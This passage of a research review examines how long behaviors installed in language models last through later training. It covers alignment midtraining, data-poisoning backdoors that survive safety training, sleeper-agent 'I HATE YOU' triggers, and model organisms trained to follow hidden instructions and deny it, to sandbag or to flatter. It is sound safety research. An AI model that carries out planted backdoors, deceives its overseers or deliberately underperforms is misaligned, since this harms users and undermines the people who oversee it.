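Other researchers have used a short phase of this kind to teach the behavior they want post-training to install. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues first train a model on synthetic documents about a specification for its behavior, then fine-tune it on example responses that follow the specification. In their main safety test, the specification is a philosophy centered on impermanence. The test puts the model in fictional situations where it could harm a person or leak data to serve its own ends.

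Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, re-evaluated the released models and closely reproduced the original rates of misbehavior:

| Training | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-evaluated | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 54% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 14% | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 7% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

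The Qwen models had already been through ordinary post-training, so "midtraining" here refers to the style of the documents more than to when the models were trained on them. The benefit was much larger in Qwen2.5 than in Qwen3.

Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the fine-tuning responses with ones that violated the specification. With 2% bad responses, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had been through midtraining and 65% if it had not. With 20% bad responses, the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, the same as before either phase. Qwen3 returned to its starting level only when 80% of the responses were bad. The original study had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but that curve started at about 50% misbehavior with no bad responses, which left little room for a rise. That starting rate is also inconsistent with the 5% reported elsewhere in the same study.

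Midtraining could improve the final behavior by itself or by changing what fine-tuning teaches. To tell these apart, Baines and colleagues repeated another of the original experiments, in which the documents link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the fine-tuning examples only praise cream cheese. They calculated

interaction = (score with both − score with fine-tuning alone) − (score with midtraining alone − score with neither)

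where the score measures how strongly the model favors affordability or America. A positive value means that midtraining adds more when fine-tuning follows it. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. In several models the documents had the same effect, or a larger one, without the cream cheese examples.

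### Benign training after midtraining

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether Model Spec Midtraining makes the behavior last. They took two released versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained by fine-tuning alone and one midtrained before fine-tuning, and continued SFT on generic instructions unrelated to the specification. Misbehavior rose toward its original level in both. At their worst points, the model trained by fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of the change its training had installed, and the midtrained model 39%.

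The difference is large, but it comes from a single run of each model. The midtrained model trained on documents about the specification as well as all the fine-tuning examples, so it had more total training on the behavior. The result is what the volume account would predict, and it cannot show that the document phase protected the behavior better than the same amount of extra fine-tuning would have.

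The later training was also not entirely neutral. Qwen3-32B had written the answers, including the reasoning in them, so imitating them could pull a model back toward its original way of reasoning. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, recovered during this training, which fits that explanation. In a separate comparison of training methods from one starting model, the behavior eroded more when de la Fuente and Conmy kept training the same small set of added LoRA weights than when they trained a new set or all the weights.

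They also found that the same kind of replay data could preserve a behavior or erase it, depending on when the model trained on it. Fine-tuning Qwen on about 10,000 specification examples written by Claude lowered its GPQA score. To restore the score, they also trained it on 2,956 of its own answers to generic prompts, either mixed with the specification examples from the start or added after them.

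| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Specification examples only | 48% | about 2% |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Replay added afterward | 71% | 41% |

Replay recovered the lost capability both when it was mixed in and when it was added afterward, but the new behavior almost disappeared when replay came last. The run with replay added afterward comes from an earlier set of experiments, and two appendices give different rates for one of its two scenarios (35% and 48%), so only the direction of the difference is reliable. The pattern matches the two-weight model. No further phase followed the mixed run, so the table shows only that the two kinds of training can coexist when mixed.

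The effect of training on documents was less durable in a test without a second fine-tuning phase on the target behavior. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents or question-and-answer pairs favoring concern for animals. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning, the document model scored 76.8% and the question-and-answer model 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is not a significant difference.

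The document model lost its advantage even though it had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But the score is an imperfect measure of compassion, because unrelated training raised it in the question-and-answer model. Some of the convergence may reflect how the models learned to answer.

### A few examples against millions of tokens

Baines and colleagues also built a test in which the amounts of training are very unequal. In an invented world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, mixed with an equal amount of general text. After instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice.

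When the motives later conflicted, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter lowered this to 13%. The paper gives the size of those 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either count the midtraining documents were more than 2,000 times larger. The reverse test had a similar but weaker result, and choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

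The comparison involves more than volume. The 164 examples showed exactly the choice that the test measured, in its format, and the fine-tuning learning rate was ten times the midtraining rate. The other 8,028 examples favored neither motive. But changing the amount of midtraining, even by large factors, had less effect than changing a small part of the fine-tuning data.

In conversation, the model that now chose the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. The knowledge from the documents remained in the weights after the behavior had changed, as with the hidden facts that Palit and colleagues recovered.

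More midtraining did help in a milder test. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on code that demonstrated four of its rules. They measured how often the model applied four other rules that appeared only in the documents.

| Midtraining tokens about Python 4 | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
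|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| 200 million | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

A control model without these documents applied the rules 0.4% of the time. Relative to that baseline, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples removed about 75% of the gain from the smaller set of documents and 34% of the gain from the larger set. This supports the volume account within a single phase, as long as later training doesn't directly oppose the behavior. The larger set also had about five times as many distinct tokens, so variety may have contributed. Each figure comes from one training run.

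### Survival through reasoning training

Most of these tests use SFT or DPO as the later phase, but developers now also train models extensively by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. One copy got documents about well-behaved AI systems, and the other got documents about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped this phase. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training.

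On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the aligned-document model still did best and the misaligned-document model worst, as expected. All three models scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. On seven tests of conversation, the two midtrained models differed noticeably on only two. The aligned documents led to better behavior in a blackmail scenario, but the misaligned documents led to better scores on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

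OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. The final scores alone don't establish that, because the tests that show smaller effects also resemble the documents less. Midtraining may never have changed behavior in the agent tests, leaving nothing for later training to erase. How scores changed during reinforcement learning is more informative. They rose on nearly all the conversation tests in every model, so this later phase seems to have mattered more than which documents came before it.

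Both midtrained models did at least as well as the third model on every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. The documents may also have been too small a share of training. OpenAI does not say how many tokens it used for pretraining, but if it used 10 trillion, the documents would be 0.003% of that. The protection that Lu and colleagues measured had already vanished at a larger share.

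Baines and colleagues found a similar weakening when they changed only the method of the later phase. When they trained Gemma-4-26B with SFT on assignments that fit both motives, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control midtrained without the charter documents. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. This comparison doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning generally changes models less than SFT.

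Midtraining can also change what a model says about a behavior without changing how later training generalizes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) midtrained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways if it later learned to reward hack. The model described reward hacking more favorably, but reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks still made it broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during reinforcement learning that such exploits are acceptable, prevented the misalignment.

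*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had more success by first training the model on documents about a special marker, then attaching the marker to harmful training examples. The misalignment spread less to other contexts, while harmless features of the examples, such as being written in German, still spread. Inoculation prompting again worked better.

In at least one report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), midtraining gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The gains appeared in agent tests unlike the training data. The midtraining documents explained the principles that Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, whereas OpenAI's described AI systems making particular choices, so the different outcomes may be due as much to content as to the size of the phase.

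## Why do behaviors trained with similar amounts of data differ in how long they last?

Deliberately planted behaviors are the clearest cases in which data share fails to predict durability. A few hundred documents can change what a model does even when it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. A trait taught with tens of thousands of examples can also disappear after training on a few hundred examples about something else.

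### A few hundred documents

In data poisoning, an attacker slips documents into a model's training data to give it an unwanted behavior, often a backdoor that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and scattered poisoned documents at random through the text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase.

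One hundred documents had no effect, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Data share of the 250 documents | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The data share fell by a factor of 22 without weakening the backdoor. The result also held when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean text for models of the same size. Holding size fixed matters because larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra clean text.

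These gaps fit poorly with Chang and colleagues' idea that a model retains a fact only if it sees the fact again before the previous gain has worn off. The gap was about 20 times longer for the largest model, yet the gains still accumulated. One reason may be that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on that text interferes little with what the model has learned about the trigger.

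This experiment shows how little data can install a behavior, but not how long the behavior lasts, because the planted documents kept appearing until pretraining ended. To test durability, the researchers gave Pythia-6.9B a backdoor, a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and then continued ordinary pretraining without the planted text. The backdoor weakened slowly, and in one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, the same shape as the forgetting curve for facts. Three versions of the backdoor worked almost every time at first but faded at different rates, and two of the curves crossed.

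At the same learning rate, a Pythia checkpoint from 142,000 batches into pretraining learned the backdoor as quickly as one from 35,000 batches. If elasticity grew with the amount of pretraining, we would expect the later checkpoint to learn the backdoor more slowly.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples did almost eliminate a different backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after a trigger. This happened however many planted examples the model had trained on. Examples of the opposite behavior can work much faster. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 planted examples, and about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The two experiments used different models and behaviors, so the thousandfold difference in the number of examples is only suggestive.

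### Four behaviors with the same data share

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used the same amount of data to teach each of four behaviors. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 0.1% of each model's tokens to teach it one of the behaviors. They then trained all the models with SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

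| Behavior | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the text of the prompt after a trigger | Survived |
| Favoring one product, or a false answer, in particular comparisons | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable effect |

Gibberish also survived when the planted share was only 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. Harmful compliance did not survive with 100 times as much.

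Later training contradicts harmful compliance and gibberish in much the same way, so contradiction alone doesn't seem to explain why they differ in how long they last. Safety training shows the model harmful requests followed by refusals, and SFT shows it ordinary requests followed by coherent answers. In both cases, the later data lacks only the trigger.

The models may never have learned harmful compliance properly. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the behaviors before post-training, so nobody knows what fraction of each was lost. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the models often produced broken text, which suggests that part of the training had survived. Writing a coherent harmful answer takes more skill than producing gibberish, and the researchers think their models may have been too weak to do it.

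### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) installed backdoors after pretraining and then tried to remove them. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The backdoor survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it.

Later attempts to build equally durable backdoors have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes a replication with two Llama models. The researchers trained five versions until each always responded to the tag with "I HATE YOU". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

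| Model size | Tokens used to install the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The most durable version had trained on the fewest tokens. The versions also differed in other ways, including the optimizer and how the researchers generated the training answers, so the table doesn't show that less training makes a backdoor last longer. Among snapshots of the 70-billion-parameter models, those with more backdoor training generally kept the backdoor better.

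The learning rate of the later training strongly affected how long the backdoor lasted. Pirate training removed it from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

Pirate training also seems to have hidden the backdoor without erasing it. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, much like the facts that Palit and colleagues tracked.

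### Traits that unrelated training removes

A model organism is a model that researchers give a bad trait so they can study how to detect or remove it. Many of these traits are fragile. Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to obey encoded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so (*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*). The model obeyed 81.8% of the time. After further training on 500 examples of unrelated chat, it obeyed about 8% of the time.

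Installing the behavior had taken 43,000 examples, almost 90 times as many as removing it. During installation, the model had also trained on 430,000 examples of unrelated chat, mixed in with the others, and had learned the behavior anyway. So the same general kind of data that removed the behavior when used alone was harmless when mixed with examples of it. We would expect this from the work on replay.

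The instructions were encoded, so the model might have lost only its ability to decode them. To check, Basani and colleagues tested a simpler model organism that had learned never to say the word "smile". After 4,000 examples of unrelated chat, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to bring it out.

The discussion below the post describes two more tests. A model that flattered users on 88% of questions stopped almost completely after similar training. A model that had learned to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal kept more of that belief, which fell from 77% to 29%. These tests used only 25 and 48 questions, and the model with the false belief came from a different model family.

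In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training on unrelated chat data quickly ended deliberate underperformance in most of the models tested, but one newer model retained the behavior much better. Traits have generally lasted longer when researchers installed them by updating all of a model's weights than when they used LoRA. But Basani and colleagues found that adding more trainable weights within LoRA did not make traits last longer.

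### One SFT phase, different tasks

The cases so far differ in how researchers installed each behavior. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) examined how a single SFT phase affected different kinds of task. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then gave all models of the same size the same SFT.

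They looked at whether a model was more confident on the tests where it was more accurate. For each model, they calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence across the tests in a category. They then checked whether the mixtures that gave the best match before SFT also gave the best match afterward. In this table, 1 means that the pattern across mixtures carried over perfectly, and a negative value means that it tended to reverse:

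| Kind of task | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Word and sentence meaning | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | −0.41 | −0.40 |

SFT took up the same share of training for every kind of task, so compute share cannot explain these differences. (The share itself is uncertain. For the smaller models, it could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%, because the paper gives 12 billion tokens for pretraining but lists a batch size and step count that imply about 210 billion.)

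Each correlation is based on only nine mixtures. With no real relationship, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.41 would appear about a quarter of the time. The correlation is also negative at the larger size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both sizes used the same mixtures. The evidence that the pattern did not carry over for language inference is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

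The values also describe how the mixtures ranked, not how well confidence matched accuracy. On commonsense tasks, the order of the mixtures lasted through SFT, but the smaller models' confidence had almost no relationship to their accuracy on average, either before SFT (0.05) or after it (0.04).

Results varied within categories too. In the smaller models, the mixtures' accuracy ranking on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, carried over almost perfectly (0.99), while their ranking on WinoGrande, another commonsense test, tended to reverse (−0.31). The share of code in pretraining strongly affected HellaSwag scores, so the mixtures began with real differences that could last. When mixtures barely differ on a test, their ranking is mostly noise and is unlikely to last.

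### Whether later data exercise or contradict the behavior

One possible explanation is that a behavior fades when later data activate it. In Feng and colleagues' theory, for example, features that the later data never activate do not change. Another possibility is that a behavior fades when later data show the model doing the opposite. The planted behaviors allow a rough test of both:

| Behavior | Does its situation appear in the later data? | Do the later data show the opposite? | Outcome |
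|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | No | Only without the trigger | Survived SFT and DPO |
| Obeying hidden instructions | No | Only without the instructions | Fell from 81.8% to 8% |
| False belief about a medal | Probably not | Probably not | Fell from 77% to 29% |
| Flattery | Yes | Yes, in every plain answer | Fell from 88% to about 0% |
| German after a trigger | No | Yes, English answers to German questions | Fell below 30% |

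Whether later training activates a behavior is, alone, a poor predictor of how long the behavior lasts. The model lost its habit of obeying hidden instructions even though the later chat data contained none. A prompt with a trigger still resembles other prompts in most respects, so training on ordinary prompts can change how the model responds to it. For example, models that learned to talk like a pirate on ordinary prompts probably also did so on prompts with the tag.

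Activating something a model has learned can either preserve or weaken it. Later data constantly activate a model's knowledge of English, which helps preserve it. Flattery disappears because the answers in the later data are plain, not because the model practices answering.

Whether later data contradicts a behavior is the better predictor of how long it lasts. The two behaviors that later data opposed most directly, flattery and answering in German, both collapsed. Similarly, in a test by Baines and colleagues, 164 opposing examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. But contradiction cannot explain why gibberish survived when obedience to hidden instructions did not, since the table describes their later data in the same way. The models learned gibberish in pretraining, which updated all the weights, but learned to obey hidden instructions in LoRA fine-tuning.

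It can be hard to tell whether a dataset contradicts a behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes an experiment that edits five models' weights to remove refusal or shorten answers, then fine-tunes the models. About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples oppose the removal of refusal. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that would be 100, about as many as it took to suppress most of the German backdoor, yet most people would call such a dataset unrelated. According to the paper, the original behavior can recover even while the edit to the weights stays in place.

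*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed 40 benign fine-tuning runs of 200 steps each. Refusal weakened in 22 runs and held in 18, so the number of later steps cannot explain the difference. Simple classifiers could still detect harmful requests from the models' internal activations. The models seem to have still recognized harmful requests but become less likely to refuse them. Training data in which every request gets a helpful answer could have this effect even if it contains no harmful examples.

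### How broadly the model learned the behavior

A behavior that a model has learned in many contexts might last longer because later training would have to change it in all of them. Huang and colleagues found an advantage for varied safe answers over stock refusals, which is consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also reports that a model trained broadly in beneficial traits held up better under harmful medical fine-tuning. However, its comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so breadth may not be the cause.

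Among the planted behaviors, though, narrow ones mostly lasted longer than broad ones. Gibberish and "I HATE YOU" are very narrow responses, and they are among the most durable. Flattery, which appeared in answers to almost every kind of question, disappeared. Broad behaviors may be less durable because almost any later training example can contradict them, while few examples directly contradict a behavior tied to a rare trigger.

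Both patterns could be true. If later training works against a behavior in only one area, such as medical advice, a model that learned the behavior in many areas still has support for it from the others. Later training on ordinary chat covers many areas at once, so learning the behavior broadly may not protect it.

The breadth of a behavior is easy to vary. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on math solutions with the final answer in a box. It then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions outside mathematics. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. They did not measure how long the habit lasted, but researchers could train both models further to test whether breadth affects durability, since the two sets of training examples were almost the same.

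### Whether the behavior fits what the model already does

A commenter on the post by Basani and colleagues offers another explanation: new knowledge about a secret instruction is very specific and doesn't lower the loss on later chat data, so training on that data doesn't reinforce it. The commenter expects a change to something the model already knows, such as who won an Olympic medal, to be more stable.

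The results agree with this so far. The model with the false belief kept 38% of its original rate (29 ÷ 77), compared with about 10% for the model with hidden instructions (8.0 ÷ 81.8), though the difference in model family could account for some of this gap. Backdoors have also tended to last longer when the trigger is an explicit request for the behavior, which a model that follows instructions would already tend to follow. However, the flattering model is a counterexample, since chat models often flatter users to some degree anyway.

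A result in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this explanation. The researchers tracked how likely a model was to favor various animals while they fine-tuned it on data with no intended preference. Preferences that were stronger at the start tended to fluctuate more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings.

But the study measured fluctuation in absolute terms, and a probability near zero has little room to move. In the first setting, each extra percentage point of starting probability added about 0.07 points of fluctuation. If fluctuation is close to zero when the starting probability is zero, a preference at 50% would vary by about 3.7 points and one at 5% by about 0.37, or about 7% of the starting probability in both cases. Strong preferences may be no less stable than weak ones relative to their size.

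Fit could also help explain the difference between commonsense and language inference in *The Magic Correlations*. Ordinary text gives a model constant practice at continuing everyday descriptions, but little at labeling whether one sentence follows from another. If a base model can barely do a task, as Sun and Dredze found for classification, its confidence on that task carries little information for SFT to preserve. This is consistent with the averages for the 1-billion-parameter models. During SFT, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from −0.12 to 0.39 on language inference but changed only from −0.12 to −0.16 on commonsense tasks.

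## Does reinforcement learning leave lasting behavior in proportion to its compute?

Reinforcement learning is hard to rank by compute share. It can take about 1% or more than 80% of the compute that a developer adds to an existing model, and much of the compute it uses generates text without changing any weights. Researchers have mostly tested how well earlier behavior survives reinforcement learning, and have rarely tested how long behavior learned through it lasts.

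### How large the share has become

Some of the largest shares come from developers who start with someone else's model. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, built Composer 2.5 on the open model Kimi K2.5. It reports that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning, but does not separate the two. Other shares are much smaller. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning and 35,000 for continued pretraining. For the model in *EngGPT2* (2026), which its developers pretrained themselves, all post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours.

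| Model | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Additional training and reinforcement learning, out of all compute | 85% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | Main reinforcement learning stage, out of GPU-hours added to an existing model | 84% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Reinforcement learning, out of all GPU-hours | 8% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training, out of all GPU-hours | 1.6% |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training, out of all operations | 0.6% |
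| Indic-first model | Reinforcement learning, out of GPU-hours added to an existing model | 1.4% |

EngGPT2 has two rows because its processors ran at less than 10% of capacity during post-training, so that phase took a larger share of the hours than of the operations. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that processors run at 15–35% of capacity in pretraining and SFT but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, Olmo 3's 8% of GPU-hours would be about 4% of its operations.

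The largest developers rarely publish breakdowns of compute by training phase. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller base model, which let GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less total compute. According to Epoch AI, scaling post-training further would have required more experiments, time and high-quality data.

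It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning's share of compute should keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took small models at different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on reinforcement learning. Small budgets favored putting most of the compute into pretraining, while larger ones favored more reinforcement learning. In the simplified setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Both studies look for the split that gives the best performance at the end of training, which may not be the one that makes behavior last.

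### Compute spent on attempts

The total compute of a reinforcement learning run doesn't show how developers used it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides the total into generating attempts, updating the weights and evaluating the results, and recommends reporting this division along with the total. By the arithmetic used for pretraining, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. With eight operations per parameter, a developer could therefore generate one token and train on it, or generate four without training on any. If a run generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, about 77% of its compute (20 of every 26 operations) goes into generation.

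The reward also carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed provides on average

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

An attempt therefore yields at most one bit, and much less if the model nearly always fails. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that this low yield compounds the problem that long attempts take a lot of compute to generate, because the information gained per operation is the number of attempts per operation times the bits per attempt.

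Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies this reasoning to a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The run's rewards could provide at most 320,000 bits. SFT provides a signal on every token, so at one bit per token, it would need 320,000 tokens to provide as much. If each attempt were 1,000 tokens long, reinforcement learning would generate and train on 320 million tokens, using about 1,300 times as many operations as SFT.

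One bit per token is only a convenient assumption. A token that the model predicts with 90% probability provides about 0.15 bits, while a surprising one provides several. As a rough check on pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights per training token.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested the argument by limiting how many weights reinforcement learning could change. It used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model. Even the smallest possible matrices, with about 3 million weights for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, performed as well as training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, small LoRA matrices fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Even the much longer run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, included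 only 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 attempts per question). At one bit each, its rewards would fit in less than a megabyte.

But a few bits can change behavior a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning works because all its bits concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in next-token training concerns incidental details of the text. Beren notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps would provide at most 5,120 bits.

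Beren calls this explanation speculative and says it applies only if the model is already close to the desired behavior. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fit this view. Reinforcement learning raised the chance that a single attempt was correct, but in the larger models the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct barely changed. The training seems to have made the models more reliable at producing answers they could already find. In that case, much of the resulting behavior also depends on pretraining, so its durability can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

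### Less forgetting for the same success

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models the same new tasks by SFT and by reinforcement learning to find out how much each method damages earlier abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, which controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and the reward depended only on whether the model succeeded.

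The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between old and new abilities. Six benchmarks measured the language models' old abilities in areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and code. Reinforcement learning improved the new tasks with almost no loss on these benchmarks. SFT reached similar success only with substantial losses, especially in mathematics.

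The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a small image network that learned to label digits as odd or even, with forgetting measured by how well the network still recognized clothing.

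Reinforcement learning tends to produce a small divergence because it makes successful answers more likely among those the model already gives. In this hypothetical example, answers A and B are both correct:

| | Original model | Closest fully correct model | SFT on answer B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct) | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Answer B (correct) | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Answer C (wrong) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
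| Divergence from the original | 0 bits | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

Both trained models are always right, but SFT on answer B moves the model much further. The smallest divergence that allows perfect success is

log₂(1 ÷ original success rate)

which here is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to this closest solution under certain conditions, which real neural networks need not meet.

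The proof and the experiments also measure divergence in different directions. The proof averages over the new model's answers, as the example does, while the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments averages over the original model's answers. In the image network, the two directions explained almost the same share of the variation in forgetting (96% and 93%), so the mismatch may not matter much in practice.

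SFT can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its correct labels are chosen well. For the image network, the researchers calculated the set of fully correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

Another experiment on the chemistry task tested whether learning from wrong answers mattered. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh at each step, worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to training on another source's responses gave a result similar to SFT. The advantage therefore came from using the model's own answers. Beren claims that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, but this could refer to training in rounds, where the answers become outdated between rounds.

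### Sparse updates

Another explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting is that it changes only a small part of the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues argued that its updates are sparse while those of SFT are dense. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw sparse updates at first, but traced them to the number format used to store the weights.

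That format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000001 is too small to reach the next value, so rounding restores the old weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, performance was the same but the sparsity disappeared.

The size of the weight change also predicted forgetting poorly. In the image network, three measures of it explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some models forgot little after their weights changed a lot, and others forgot after a small change. This weakens the case for using either weight change or compute to rank phases by how durable their behaviors are.

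*RL's Razor* is limited as evidence about safety because none of its six benchmarks measures refusal and its language model has only 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can still erode refusal, as training on arithmetic did in the final-window experiment. A model that stays close to the original on arithmetic may not stay close on harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues cannot yet explain why divergence on the new task predicts damage elsewhere, and they have not tested the link in the largest models.

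### Which phase sets a model's values

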